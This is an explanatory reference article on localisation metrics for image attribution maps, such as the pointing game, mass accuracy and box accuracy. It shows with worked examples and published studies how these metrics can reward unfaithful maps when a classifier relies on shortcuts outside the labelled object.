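# Localisation metrics for attribution maps when a model does not use the expected object

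## How is an attribution map scored for localisation?

An attribution map gives each pixel of an image (or each part of another kind of input, such as the words of a text) a value that represents how much it contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. Researchers also call these maps saliency maps or heatmaps, since software usually displays them as a coloured layer over the image. A localisation metric measures how closely the map's high values coincide with a region that an evaluator marked in advance. This expected region, written $R$, is nearly always the object that the image's label names. The resulting number is called a localisation score.

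Most of the models under study are image classifiers, which take the pixel values of a photograph and return one score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "tabby cat". The class with the highest score is the prediction. The typical classifier is a convolutional neural network, a stack of layers in which small filters slide over the image. Filters in the early layers respond to edges and colours, and filters in the late layers respond to object parts and whole objects. Each filter produces a grid of responses called a feature map. The training photographs are labelled with a class name but not the object's position, so the classifier has to learn any link between a class and a place in the picture from the photographs and class names alone.

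### Where the maps come from

Gradient-based methods measure how sensitive the class score is to a small change in each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear classifier, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image it can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are the gradient. The paper therefore uses the absolute gradient as the map, keeping the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel. Later variants multiply the gradient by the pixel value (Gradient × Input), average the gradient over noisy copies of the image (SmoothGrad), or discard negative gradients during the backward pass (guided backpropagation).

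Class activation maps come from the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that average each feature map over the whole image and then compute the class score as a weighted sum of the averages. Their map for class $c$ applies the same weights before the averaging:

$$M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(x,y)$$

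Here $f_k(x,y)$ is the response of filter $k$ at position $(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ is its weight for class $c$. Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks without the averaging step by replacing the weights with averaged gradients and setting negative results to zero. These maps are coarse, often 14 by 14 or 7 by 7 cells, and software stretches them to the size of the image.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs roughly in proportion to their contributions. Excitation Backprop is a closely related method that uses only the connections with positive weights.

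Occlusion methods don't need access to the network's internals. The experimenter covers one patch of the image, reruns the classifier and records the drop in the class score as that patch's importance, then repeats this across the image.

### Overlap with the object

Researchers first compared attribution maps with objects in order to locate the objects. Hand-drawn boxes are expensive, so Simonyan and colleagues tried to get boxes from a classifier trained without any. They expected the pixels with the largest gradients to lie on the object. They took the top 5% of pixels as a sample of the object's colours and the bottom 30% as a sample of the background, used a segmentation algorithm to extend both samples across the image, and drew a box around the largest connected piece. In the 2013 edition of ILSVRC, the annual contest on the ImageNet photograph collection, their top-5 error was 46.4%,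 meaning that for 46.4% of test images, none of five guesses combined the right class with a well-placed box. The winner, which had trained on hand-drawn boxes, had an error of 29.9%.

Zhou and colleagues used a simpler rule. They kept every position above 20% of the map's maximum and drew the smallest box that enclosed the largest connected region. Their top-5 error on the 2014 contest was 42.9%, which fell to 37.1% when they added heuristics for submitting several boxes. AlexNet, an earlier network trained with boxes, had an error of 34.2%.

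The measure behind such results is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

An evaluator can apply it directly, with $A$ as the set of pixels above a threshold $\tau$ and $B$ as the expected region. Box accuracy adds two steps. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, write it as

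$$\mathrm{BoxAcc}(\tau,\delta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{IoU}(\mathrm{box}(M_i,\tau),B_i)\ge\delta\big]$$

where $\mathrm{box}(M_i,\tau)$ is the tightest box around the largest connected piece of map $i$ above the threshold, $B_i$ is the annotated box, and $\delta$ is usually 0.5. The contest error also requires the right class; box accuracy in this form takes the class as given and tests the position alone.

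Both measures discard the importance values after thresholding, and both penalise a map that covers only part of the object. That makes sense for finding objects but is odd for testing explanations, because a classifier may well recognise a dog by its head. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) make this objection to IoU in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. Simonyan and colleagues had already added the segmentation step because a map might mark only the most distinctive part of an object.

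The choice of threshold is another weakness. Choe and colleagues showed that years of reported gains over class activation maps (from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet, for instance) owed much to how each team chose $\tau$ and other settings. When they tuned every method on the same small set of annotated images, the five newer methods brought no major improvement. They therefore report box accuracy at each method's best threshold, and in a later version they average it over $\delta$ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

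### The highest pixel

The pointing game uses no threshold. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* for crowded scenes, to test whether the map for "dog" highlights the dog or the sofa. For each class present in an image, the evaluator finds the highest-valued pixel in that class's map and counts a hit if the pixel lies on an annotated object of the class.

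$$\mathrm{Acc}=\frac{\#\text{hits}}{\#\text{hits}+\#\text{misses}}$$

Zhang and colleagues computed this for each category and averaged over categories. They also extended every annotated region by 15 pixels on each side, because some of the maps they compared had only 7 cells along the short side and were too coarse for a stricter test. This margin is lenient for small objects, since a square object 30 pixels wide becomes a target 60 pixels wide, with four times the area.

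Only the location of the map's highest pixel affects the score. A map with one sharp peak on the dog and a map with high values across the entire room get the same score if their highest pixels are in the same place.

### The share inside the region

Arras and colleagues wanted scores that use the whole map without requiring it to fill the object. Write $M_p\ge 0$ for the importance of pixel $p$. Mass accuracy is the share of the total importance that falls in the expected region:

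$$\text{Mass accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{p\in R}M_p}{\sum_{p}M_p}$$

Other papers call the same quantity the energy-based pointing game. Rank accuracy uses only the order of the pixels. If the expected region has $K$ pixels, the evaluator takes the $K$ highest pixels of the map, the set $P_K$, and counts how many of them lie in the region:

$$\text{Rank accuracy}=\frac{|P_K\cap R|}{K}$$

Mass accuracy doesn't measure coverage, so a map with all its importance on one pixel of the object scores 1. Small values on many background pixels can also add up and lower the score considerably. They don't affect rank accuracy as long as the object's pixels still rank highest, but rank accuracy doesn't reflect how much the pixel values differ. Both metrics penalise a pixel just outside the object's outline as much as one in the far corner of the image.

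These formulas require one non-negative number per pixel, but many methods return three signed numbers, one for each colour channel. The score depends on how the evaluator combines them. If a map has total importance +3 on the object, and +1 and −2 on two parts of the background, setting negative values to zero gives a mass accuracy of 3/4, while taking absolute values gives 3/6. Arras and colleagues found no agreed rule, so they tried ten and reported the best result for each method and metric.

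### A worked example

An example image is 10 by 10 pixels and has an object box four pixels high and five wide, away from the image's edges. The box is the expected region and covers 20 of the 100 pixels. The uniform map gives every pixel 0.01. The half-object map gives 0.1 to each of the ten pixels in the upper half of the box and zero to all others.

Mass accuracy is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 for the uniform map and 10 × 0.1 = 1 for the half-object map. In the pointing game, all 100 pixels of the uniform map tie for the maximum, so a random choice among them hits the box with probability 0.2. A tolerance of one pixel enlarges the target to 6 by 7, or 42 pixels, and raises the probability to 0.42. The half-object map scores a hit with or without the tolerance.

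Rank accuracy is the fraction of the 20 highest-valued pixels that fall on the object. In the half-object map, ten of these pixels have positive values, and all ten are on the object. The other ten are chosen from 90 pixels tied at zero, ten of which are in the lower half of the box. If ties are broken at random, on average 10 × 10/90 ≈ 1.1 of the chosen pixels fall on the object, giving an expected score of 11.1/20 ≈ 0.56. Software that breaks ties by position could return anything from 0.5 to 1.

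For the overlap measures, the threshold is 20% of the maximum. All 100 pixels of the uniform map pass it, so the IoU is 20/100 = 0.2. The box around them is the whole image, which fails at $\delta$ = 0.5. Ten pixels of the half-object map pass, so the IoU is 10/20 = 0.5. The box around them also has an IoU of 0.5, which counts as correct because it meets the limit exactly.

The last column of the table gives the chance level, which is the expected score after randomly shuffling a map's values over the image. For the pointing game, mass accuracy and rank accuracy, it equals the share of the image that the target region covers. For IoU, it depends on how many pixels pass the threshold. It is about 0.07 for ten random pixels, about 0.11 for twenty, and 0.2 when every pixel passes. The chance level for box accuracy has no simple formula. Shuffled maps tend to give either a tiny box or one that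 spans nearly the whole image, and both fail in this example. The whole-image box would pass if the object filled at least half the image.

| Metric | Uniform map | Half-object map | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, no tolerance | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Pointing game, one-pixel tolerance | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Mass accuracy | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| IoU, threshold at 20% of maximum | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.07 to 0.20 |
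| Box accuracy, $\delta$ = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | near 0 |

Small changes to the half-object map greatly affect some of these scores. If the map shrinks to a block of 2 by 4 pixels, the box overlap drops to 0.4, so box accuracy falls from 1 to 0 while mass accuracy stays at 1. If the map is instead a thin L of eight pixels along the object's left and bottom edges, the tightest box around it is the object's own box, so box accuracy is 1 even though the marked pixels overlap with the object by only 0.4.

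A raw score means little without the chance level, which depends on object size. Zhang and colleagues called the pointing game trivial for images with one large object and reported a second score for a difficult subset, in which the object covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. A chance level based only on object size understates what a map can score without any information from the model, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle.

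### Published cases of disagreement

The metrics can also give very different scores for the same real map. In *The Weighting Game*, Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022) proposed a version of mass accuracy in which the evaluator first widens the object's outline with a 9 by 9 pixel filter, because the edge of an object may matter for recognising it. One of their examples is a map for the class "person" from a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The map scores 100% in the pointing game because its highest-scoring pixel lies on the person, but only 14.7% of its total importance lies there, and the rest is spread over the scene. A map for "zebra" also scores 100% in the pointing game, with 61.6% of its importance inside the outline. A map for "horse" scores 0% because its peak falls just outside the outline, though 64.6% of its importance is on the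 horse.

How poor a score of 14.7% is again depends on the size of the widened outline, since a uniform map would also score 14.7% if the outline covered that share of the picture. But no correction for chance would reconcile the two results, because one depends on a single pixel and the other on the sum of all pixels.

Raatikainen and Rahtu's results on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects, suggest that disagreements between mass and the pointing game on single images do not average out. They compared six methods on ResNet50, a standard convolutional network. Guided backpropagation came third by mass, at 24.5%, and last in the pointing game, at 25.9%. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored higher than guided backpropagation in the pointing game, at 29.8%, but lower by mass, at 20.4%. Resolution is a plausible reason, because a coarse map can peak in the right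 place and still spill over the outline on every side.

Zhang and colleagues had found a larger reversal in the paper that introduced the pointing game. Their contrastive maps subtract the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which cancels whatever the two have in common. With GoogleNet on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, these maps scored 85.1% in the pointing game, against 79.3% for the plain maps. But when the task was to draw a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs, the contrastive maps had an error of 57.0%, against 38.7% for the plain ones. The subtraction leaves only the most distinctive part of the object, which is enough for pointing but not for drawing a box around the whole object. Neither result shows which map describes the network better.

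Two methods can also score about the same on one metric and far apart on another. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, scored eight gradient-based methods on 1,500 ImageNet images. On a standard network, SmoothGrad (0.55) and their own method (0.54) were nearly level on attribution mass inside the box. But their method scored 0.87 and SmoothGrad 0.50 on the share of attribution inside the box that is positive. The second metric relies on the assumption that every feature in the box is relevant to the label, which they call naive. They also report that many boxes miss relevant objects or take in too much.

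### From contest entry to standard test

Attribution maps were used to find objects in 2013, and by 2016 the comparison with objects was also used to rank the maps. The formulas hardly changed, and software has since made them routine. Quantus, a Python library for evaluating explanations, offers seven localisation metrics according to its *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics*: the pointing game, top-K intersection, mass accuracy, rank accuracy, attribution localisation, AUC and focus. Some of these are very similar. The package description on PyPI defines attribution localisation as the positive attribution inside the object divided by the total positive attribution, which is mass accuracy with negative values set to zero. Top-K intersection resembles rank accuracy, except that the user chooses the number of pixels. According to the same description, the region can be a box, an outline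 or one cell of a grid of images.

A program's name doesn't reliably indicate what it computes. InterpretDL, another library, has a class called PointGame that cites the original paper but returns precision, recall and related measures of overlap with a box, not the hit rate. Its default threshold is 25% of the map's maximum.

As an example of current practice, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses Quantus to score maps against object outlines for ImageNet. It describes localisation metrics as a test of whether explanations highlight "the correct spatial regions", and lists faithfulness and robustness as separate tests. For its localisation scores, it turns off the Quantus option to take absolute values of the maps. It also selects a layer for each method automatically, by evaluating every combination of layer and formula on validation images across all the metrics. Localisation scores can therefore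 affect which map a user gets, as well as how that map is rated.

### Faithful and plausible

"Correct" here can mean plausible or faithful, a distinction that *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) drew for language models and that also applies to images. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An attribution map is therefore plausible if its high values fall where a person expects them, and faithful if they fall on the used evidence, the parts of the input on which the output depends.

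An explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg consider plausible but unfaithful explanations especially dangerous where the reasoning itself matters, as when a judge reads an explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

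They conclude from this that a test of faithfulness should not use human-provided labels. Such labels reflect people's prior expectations of what the model should do, so agreement with them measures plausibility. They add that faithfulness is a matter of degree and that no explanation is likely to be completely faithful.

An object box is a label of this kind, so by their rule every metric defined above measures plausibility. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) likewise calls the objective of localisation metrics "agnostic to model fidelity". The *User guidelines* for the Quantus toolkit trace most evaluation metrics to what a user may expect from an explanation, even where the measure looks objective, and give localisation as the example.

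The rule may be too strict for some cases. If an evaluator knows from another source that the classifier relies on the object, the box marks the evidence used as well as the expected region, and a high score does count in favour of faithfulness. The evaluator cannot learn from the score whether the classifier relies on the object. InterpretDL's evaluation function takes a box and a map as inputs and, according to its documentation, "This method does not need models."

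## Why does an accurate map score badly when the model ignores the expected object?

A faithful map highlights the evidence the model used. If the model relies on something other than the expected object, the map does not match the expected region, so it gets a low score even though it is correct.

*A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* states the assumption behind these metrics, that an accurate explanation "must assign high relevance to the foreground object features". It also warns that a method that always favours the foreground will score well whatever the model does. Other authors use the assumption without this warning. For example, *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, treats a higher share of importance inside the object's region as a sign of higher fidelity.

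### The baseball bat

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that predicts "baseball bat" for a photograph of a player. An evaluator expects the map to mark the bat, but the classifier may have learned to recognise bats from the presence of a hitter and a glove. In that case, a faithful map marks the hitter and the glove and leaves the bat blank, so it scores close to zero. A map that marks only the bat gets a high score even though it is wrong about what the classifier used.

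A classifier could also follow a conditional rule, such as relying on the glove when a hitter is present and on the bat otherwise. The evidence it uses then changes from image to image, so no single kind of object is the right expected region for the whole test set. Kim and colleagues point out that the usual evaluations assume the simplest case, in which the model relies only on the labelled object.

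Kim and colleagues argue that a classifier with high test accuracy may not be using the expected object, because datasets often contain shortcuts, and a shortcut present in both the training and test images raises accuracy on both. They write that evaluations that assume an accurate classifier uses the expected object "have confounded the correctness of the explanation with the correctness of the model".

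In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) changed ImageNet photographs by amounts too small for people to see, choosing changes that raised the score of the correct class. VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, then classified 99.956% of the altered photographs correctly with random weights. On the original photographs, the untrained network classified 0.102% correctly and a trained copy 72.230%. The Grad-CAM maps of the trained network highlighted the objects, and those of the untrained network did not. Anyone who knew only the accuracies and the maps would blame Grad-CAM, although the untrained network had never learned what the objects look like. The set-up is contrived, since Wang and Wang computed the changes for that particular network, but it shows that accuracy alone is not evidence that a model relies on the object.

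### The score of a perfect map

The following derivation for mass accuracy is this reference's own. Let $T(p)$ be the share of the used evidence that comes from pixel $p$, and let $A(p)$ be the map's importance at $p$ divided by the map's total. Both are non-negative and sum to 1 over the image. For any set of pixels $S$, write $T(S)$ and $A(S)$ for the sums over that set. Mass accuracy is then $s=A(R)$, and the inside share is $\rho=T(R)$. A perfect map has $A=T$, so its score is

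$$s=A(R)=T(R)=\rho$$

A perfect map therefore scores $\rho$, and reaches 1 only if all the used evidence lies in the expected region.

The total variation distance measures how far a map is from the used evidence. It is the largest difference between the two distributions on any set of pixels:

$$d(A,T)=\max_{S}\,|A(S)-T(S)|=\tfrac12\sum_p|A(p)-T(p)|$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no pixel in common. It can also be read as the fraction of the map's importance that would have to move to turn $A$ into $T$. The expected region $R$ is one of the sets over which the maximum runs, so

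$$d(A,T)\ge|s-\rho|$$

If $\rho$ is 0.15, a map with a score of 1 has at least 85% of its importance in the wrong place. No better lower bound is possible from $s$ and $\rho$ alone, because rescaling $T$ separately inside and outside $R$ produces a map with score $s$ at exactly this distance from $T$. However, a map that scores exactly $\rho$ can still be far from $T$.

The bound also holds for averages over a test set: the mean distance is at least the gap between the mean score and the mean inside share. Adding test images therefore doesn't help if the model uses the same shortcut in all of them.

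The derivation assumes that importance is non-negative and can be divided among pixels. $T$ therefore cannot account for evidence against a class, such as stripes that lower the score for "horse". Dividing importance is a problem when parts of an image work together. If a classifier needs both the hitter and the glove, covering either one removes the whole score, so all the importance could be assigned to either. If either the object or a watermark is enough, covering just one of them doesn't change the score, so occlusion gives both zero importance and $\rho$ is undefined. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added, splits the importance equally in both cases and gives $\rho$ = 0.5 in the object and watermark case.

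The shares also depend on how a part's absence is defined. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of such choices. An evaluator can replace the missing part with values drawn without regard to the rest of the input, or only with values that fit the parts still visible. The two options agree only if the parts are statistically independent, which a hitter and a bat are not. The evaluator therefore has to define importance before calculating $\rho$. Changing the definition changes $\rho$, but the perfect score is below 1 under any definition that places some of the evidence outside the box.

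### A model that reads a tag

The 10 by 10 image from the previous section has an object box four pixels high and five wide. We now add a tag of 2 by 5 pixels in a bottom corner, which could be a photographer's watermark that appears mostly on pictures of one class. The model draws 15% of its evidence evenly from the box, or 0.0075 per pixel, and 85% evenly from the tag, or 0.085 per pixel.

The table compares four maps of this model. The faithful map equals the used evidence. The uniform map gives every pixel 0.01. The outline map spreads all its importance over the 14 pixels along the inside edge of the box. The wrong-corner map puts 15% of its importance in the box, like the faithful map, but puts the other 85% on ten top-corner pixels that have no effect on the model. IoU uses a threshold of 20% of the maximum, and ties are broken at random.

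| Map | Mass accuracy | Pointing game | Rank accuracy | IoU | Distance from used evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.15 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Outline | 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.895 |
| Wrong corner | 0.15 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.85 |

Mass accuracy ranks the outline map first, although that map is the furthest of the four from the evidence the model used. The uniform map, which contains no information about the model or the image, comes second. The faithful map ties for last with a map that puts most of its importance on irrelevant pixels. The pointing game and IoU give the same ranking.

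Rank accuracy does somewhat better. The box pixels contribute little, but they still rank above the empty background, so the faithful map scores 0.50 and the uniform map 0.20. This advantage disappears if the model doesn't use the box. The faithful map's rank accuracy then falls to about 0.11, because its top 20 pixels fall on the object only by chance. The outline map scores highest in both cases.

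A faithful map has a lower mass accuracy than a uniform map whenever $\rho$ is smaller than the share of the image that the box covers. It also scores lower than any map that puts more than $\rho$ of its mass inside the box, whatever that map is based on.

The reversal can also happen gradually. Suppose a method has a setting $\lambda$ that blends the faithful map ($\lambda = 0$) with an even fill of the object box ($\lambda = 1$). Mass accuracy is $0.15+0.85\lambda$ and the distance from the used evidence is $0.85\lambda$, so both rise by the same amount as $\lambda$ increases. An evaluator who picks the setting with the best mass accuracy will therefore choose the filled box.

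Wang and Wang produced a similar reversal with a real classifier for handwritten digits, a sparse linear model. Each class score is a sum of pixel values multiplied by weights, most of them zero. The map shows these products, which are the pixels' exact contributions to the score. With boxes drawn around the digits, this map scored 100% in the pointing game. Wang and Wang then changed the weight of the top-left pixel by the same amount for all ten classes, enough to make it the largest contributor. The model's accuracy stayed at 79.51% because all class scores rose equally, but the pointing game score fell to 0%.

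In this example, the localisation result for an exact map of a class score goes from the best possible to the worst without any prediction changing. This holds even if one objects that the corner pixel never affects which digit wins. If only differences between classes count as evidence, the pixel is irrelevant and a map of the raw class score is the wrong map to test.

### What a low score can mean

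A mass accuracy of 0.15 could come from a perfect map of a model with $\rho$ = 0.15, or from a poor map of a model that relies entirely on the object. In the second case, at least 85% of the map's importance is misplaced. The evaluator observes $s$ but neither $\rho$ nor the distance, so any value of $\rho$ from 0 to 1 is possible.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) describe the same ambiguity for people who inspect maps by eye in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a University of Tübingen textbook. A surprising map may be a failed explanation of a sound model, or it may correctly expose a flaw in the model or the data, and the viewer can't tell which by looking at the map. Similarly, a method that scores lower at finding object boxes may still explain the model better than one that scores higher.

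A mismatch between the map and the expected object can come from the model or from a poor attribution method, which produces mismatches even on a model that uses the object as intended. Wang and Wang would attribute any mismatch to the model, on the grounds that explanations exist to find such mismatches, but this is too generous to attribution methods. Only separate evidence about the model can show whether the model or the method is responsible.

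A medical case shows how hard the decision can be. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. Radiologists had outlined every tumour. The network classified 93.63% of test slices correctly, yet its Grad-CAM maps had a mass accuracy of 11.17% and a pointing game score of 27.24%. For pituitary tumours, it classified 94.87% of slices correctly, but the maps had a mass accuracy of 3.21% and a pointing game score of 7.13%.

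One explanation is that the network uses parts of the image other than the tumour. Earlier work on the same dataset had found that tumour type can be predicted without the tumour, from the anatomy in view and from how slices were selected. Another explanation is that Grad-CAM highlights the wrong regions. Its maps have only 12 by 12 cells at this image size, so they would extend beyond a small tumour even if the network used nothing else. Akter and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right.

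A second network was trained with an added penalty that pushes the Grad-CAM map of a transformed image to match the transformed map of the original. Mass accuracy rose to 18.01% and the pointing game score to 36.02%. Tests that alter the image gave no consistent sign of better faithfulness. The insertion test, which restores pixels to a baseline image in the map's order of importance and records how quickly the class probability rises, improved from 0.73 to 0.78. The deletion test, which removes pixels in the same order and where lower is better, worsened from 0.36 to 0.41. A third test, which removes whole regions, gave 0.57 for both networks.

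These differences are small compared with the variation between test splits, and the tests depend on what replaces the missing pixels. The second network may also use different evidence from the first, so a rise in the score could come from a change in $\rho$, a change in the maps' accuracy, or both.

### When the background predicts the label better

In the examples so far, a particular network relies on the wrong thing. Choe and colleagues proved a related result that applies even to a perfect learner (Lemma 3.1 of their paper on box accuracy). They consider locating objects after training on class labels alone, and treat an image as a collection of patches. Each patch shows one cue, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet, sky or water. A patch's score is the true probability that the image belongs to the class given that cue, $p(Y=1\mid M)$. The learner knows this probability exactly, so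 any failure comes from the data.

The lemma states that some threshold on the score separates the object from the background if and only if every foreground cue $M^{fg}$ and every background cue $M^{bg}$ satisfy

$$\frac{p(Y=1\mid M^{fg})}{p(Y=1\mid M^{bg})}\ge 1$$

apart from exceptions of probability zero. If the condition holds, the threshold can sit between the weakest foreground cue and the strongest background cue. If one background cue predicts the class better than one foreground cue, any threshold low enough to include the foreground cue also lets in the background cue.

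The example in the paper is a duck whose feet predict "duck" less well than the water around it. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, the journal version, expand the ratio with Bayes' rule:

$$\alpha=\frac{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{feet})}{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{water})}=\frac{p(\text{feet}\mid\text{duck})}{p(\text{water}\mid\text{duck})}\cdot\frac{p(\text{water})}{p(\text{feet})}$$

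An example with invented numbers shows how the condition fails. Suppose half of the images are of ducks, and every image has the same number of patches. The table gives the share of patches that show each cue and the resulting probability that a patch with that cue comes from a duck image. The heads and feet in the other images belong to similar birds, such as geese.

| Cue | Share of patches in duck images | Share of patches in other images | p(duck given cue) |
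|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 8% | 0.4% | 0.95 |
| Water | 40% | 5% | 0.89 |
| Feet | 2% | 1% | 0.67 |

The ratio $\alpha$ for feet and water is 0.67/0.89 = 0.75. A threshold of 0.9 keeps the head but loses the feet. Lowering it to 0.6 keeps the feet but also includes all the water. The pointing game still records a hit when the head is visible, but when the duck's head is underwater, the highest-scoring patch is water and the result is a miss.

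The failure depends on how much more common a cue is in duck images than in other images. Choe and colleagues attribute it to the abundance of water in duck photographs, but abundance alone doesn't cause it. If water were just as common in the other images, $p(\text{duck}\mid\text{water})$ would be 0.5, and the feet would be the better cue even though they cover a twentieth of the area. If no other bird had similar feet, $p(\text{duck}\mid\text{feet})$ would be 1 however rarely the feet appeared.

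Choe and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which change the data. One is to collect more duck images with visible feet. With these numbers, the feet would have to make up at least 8% of the patches. The other is to add images of water without ducks until water covers at least 20% of the patches in the non-duck images.

Marking the water is correct for someone who wants to know what predicts the label "duck", even though it is a failure for someone who wants to find ducks. The lemma concerns the statistics of the data, so it doesn't show that a trained network uses the water. But a network trained only to predict the label gains more from the water than from the feet, and nothing in the training objective indicates which of them belongs to the duck.

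### Verified models and comparisons on one model

Localisation metrics are easiest to defend when the evaluator knows that the model uses only the object. In that case $\rho = 1$ and the bound becomes $d(A,T)\ge 1-s$, so a low score proves that the map is wrong. If the evaluator knows only that $\rho$ is at least 0.9, a map scoring 0.5 still has at least 40% of its importance in the wrong place.

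A high score proves much less, even on a verified model. If a classifier recognises dogs by their heads, a map that marks only the tail still scores 1, although it marks none of the pixels the classifier used. Wang and Wang overlook this in their table of possible cases, which assigns a low score to every unfaithful explanation of a model with plausible reasoning.

A second defence of localisation metrics is that they rank maps fairly when all the maps come from one network and one set of images, because any quirks of the network lower every map's score equally. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) claims, more cautiously, that the pointing game compares variants of a single method, such as different settings, more representatively than a few example images do. It describes the best-scoring settings as a reasonable starting point but not necessarily the best for attribution. It also notes that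 the misses may be the most insightful cases, because they can show that a classifier uses the background.

Keeping the model fixed keeps $\rho$ fixed, but the handicap still differs between maps. All four maps in the tag example belong to one model, and their ranking is still reversed. A map loses points for the importance it places outside the box, so when most of the evidence lies there, the maps that show it accurately lose the most. A higher score means a smaller minimum error when every map scores below $\rho$, but a larger one when they score above it. If $\rho$ is 0.6, a map that scores 0.95 beats one that scores 0.55, although the first has at least 35% of its importance in the wrong place and the second may have as little as 5%.

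*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) offers some evidence from a real network. It compares Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps of one trained model on 200 test images. The Grad-CAM++ maps fit tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps cover the whole hand and somewhat more. Mass accuracy would favour Grad-CAM++ if the fingers were the expected region, but Grad-CAM did better on every faithfulness measure, including insertion and deletion. With only the region that Grad-CAM++ marked as input, the model's confidence fell by 97.40% on average, which the paper attributes to the loss of context that the network uses.

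Some of that drop may be due to the size of the region, since a smaller region leaves less of the image wherever it is placed. Size is less of a problem for insertion and deletion, which follow the order of the pixels and need no cut-off. The comparison covers only two methods and one network, but its results are what we would expect when some of the evidence the model uses lies outside the region a person would mark.

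## How can one test whether a model uses the object, and how often does it not?

An evaluator can test whether a model uses the object by editing the image and recording how the class score changes. The edits need an outline of the object or a box around it, but no attribution map, so they provide separate evidence about the model, which a localisation score lacks.

### What each edit can establish

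One test is to paint over or blur the object and leave the background unchanged. If the score stays high, the model did not need the object in that image. It may use only the background, or either one may be enough. If the score drops sharply, the model needed the object, though it may have needed the background too.

The opposite edit keeps the object and replaces the background with a plain colour, noise or scenery from an unrelated photograph. A high score then means the object alone is enough for the prediction, while a low score means either that the prediction depended on the original background or that the edit itself disturbed it.

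Putting the object in a foreign scene is a harsher test. Arras and colleagues cite classifiers that miss a cow on a beach and others that report a herd of sheep on an empty green hillside. A foreign scene removes the usual background's support and adds support for other classes, so the test exaggerates the background's share. Suppose a cow contributes 6 points to the lead of "cow" over its nearest rival and the meadow contributes 2, so the inside share $\rho$ is 0.75. A neutral background lowers the lead from 8 to 6, a loss of a quarter. A beach that adds 2 points to the rival lowers the lead from 8 to 4, a loss of half, which would suggest that $\rho$ is only 0.5.

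How an evaluator removes the object also matters, because a grey patch in the shape of a dog still shows the dog's outline. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) therefore compares three methods: greying out the object's pixels, greying out its whole bounding box, and covering the box with a tile copied from beside it. The two box methods hide the outline but also destroy some of the background.

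### Why a ratio of score drops can mislead

It is tempting to read $\rho$ directly from the first edit, as the fraction of the score that disappears with the object. Write $v_{OB}$ for the class score of the full image, $v_O$ for the object alone and $v_B$ for the background alone, and let an image with neither score 0. The ratio is

$$L=\frac{v_{OB}-v_B}{v_{OB}}$$

The table applies it to four simple models that each give the full image a score of 1. The last column is the inside share according to the Shapley value.

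| Model | Object alone | Background alone | Drop without object | Drop without background | Ratio $L$ | Shapley $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the object | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses only the background | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either suffices | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Needs both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The ratio gives the right answer for the models that use only one part. In the other two cases it has the same weakness as occlusion, giving the object no credit if the background can replace it and all the credit if the model needs it. Without further assumptions, a share only makes sense if the two drops add up to the full score. They add up to 1 in the first two rows, to 0 when either part suffices, and to 2 when the model needs both.

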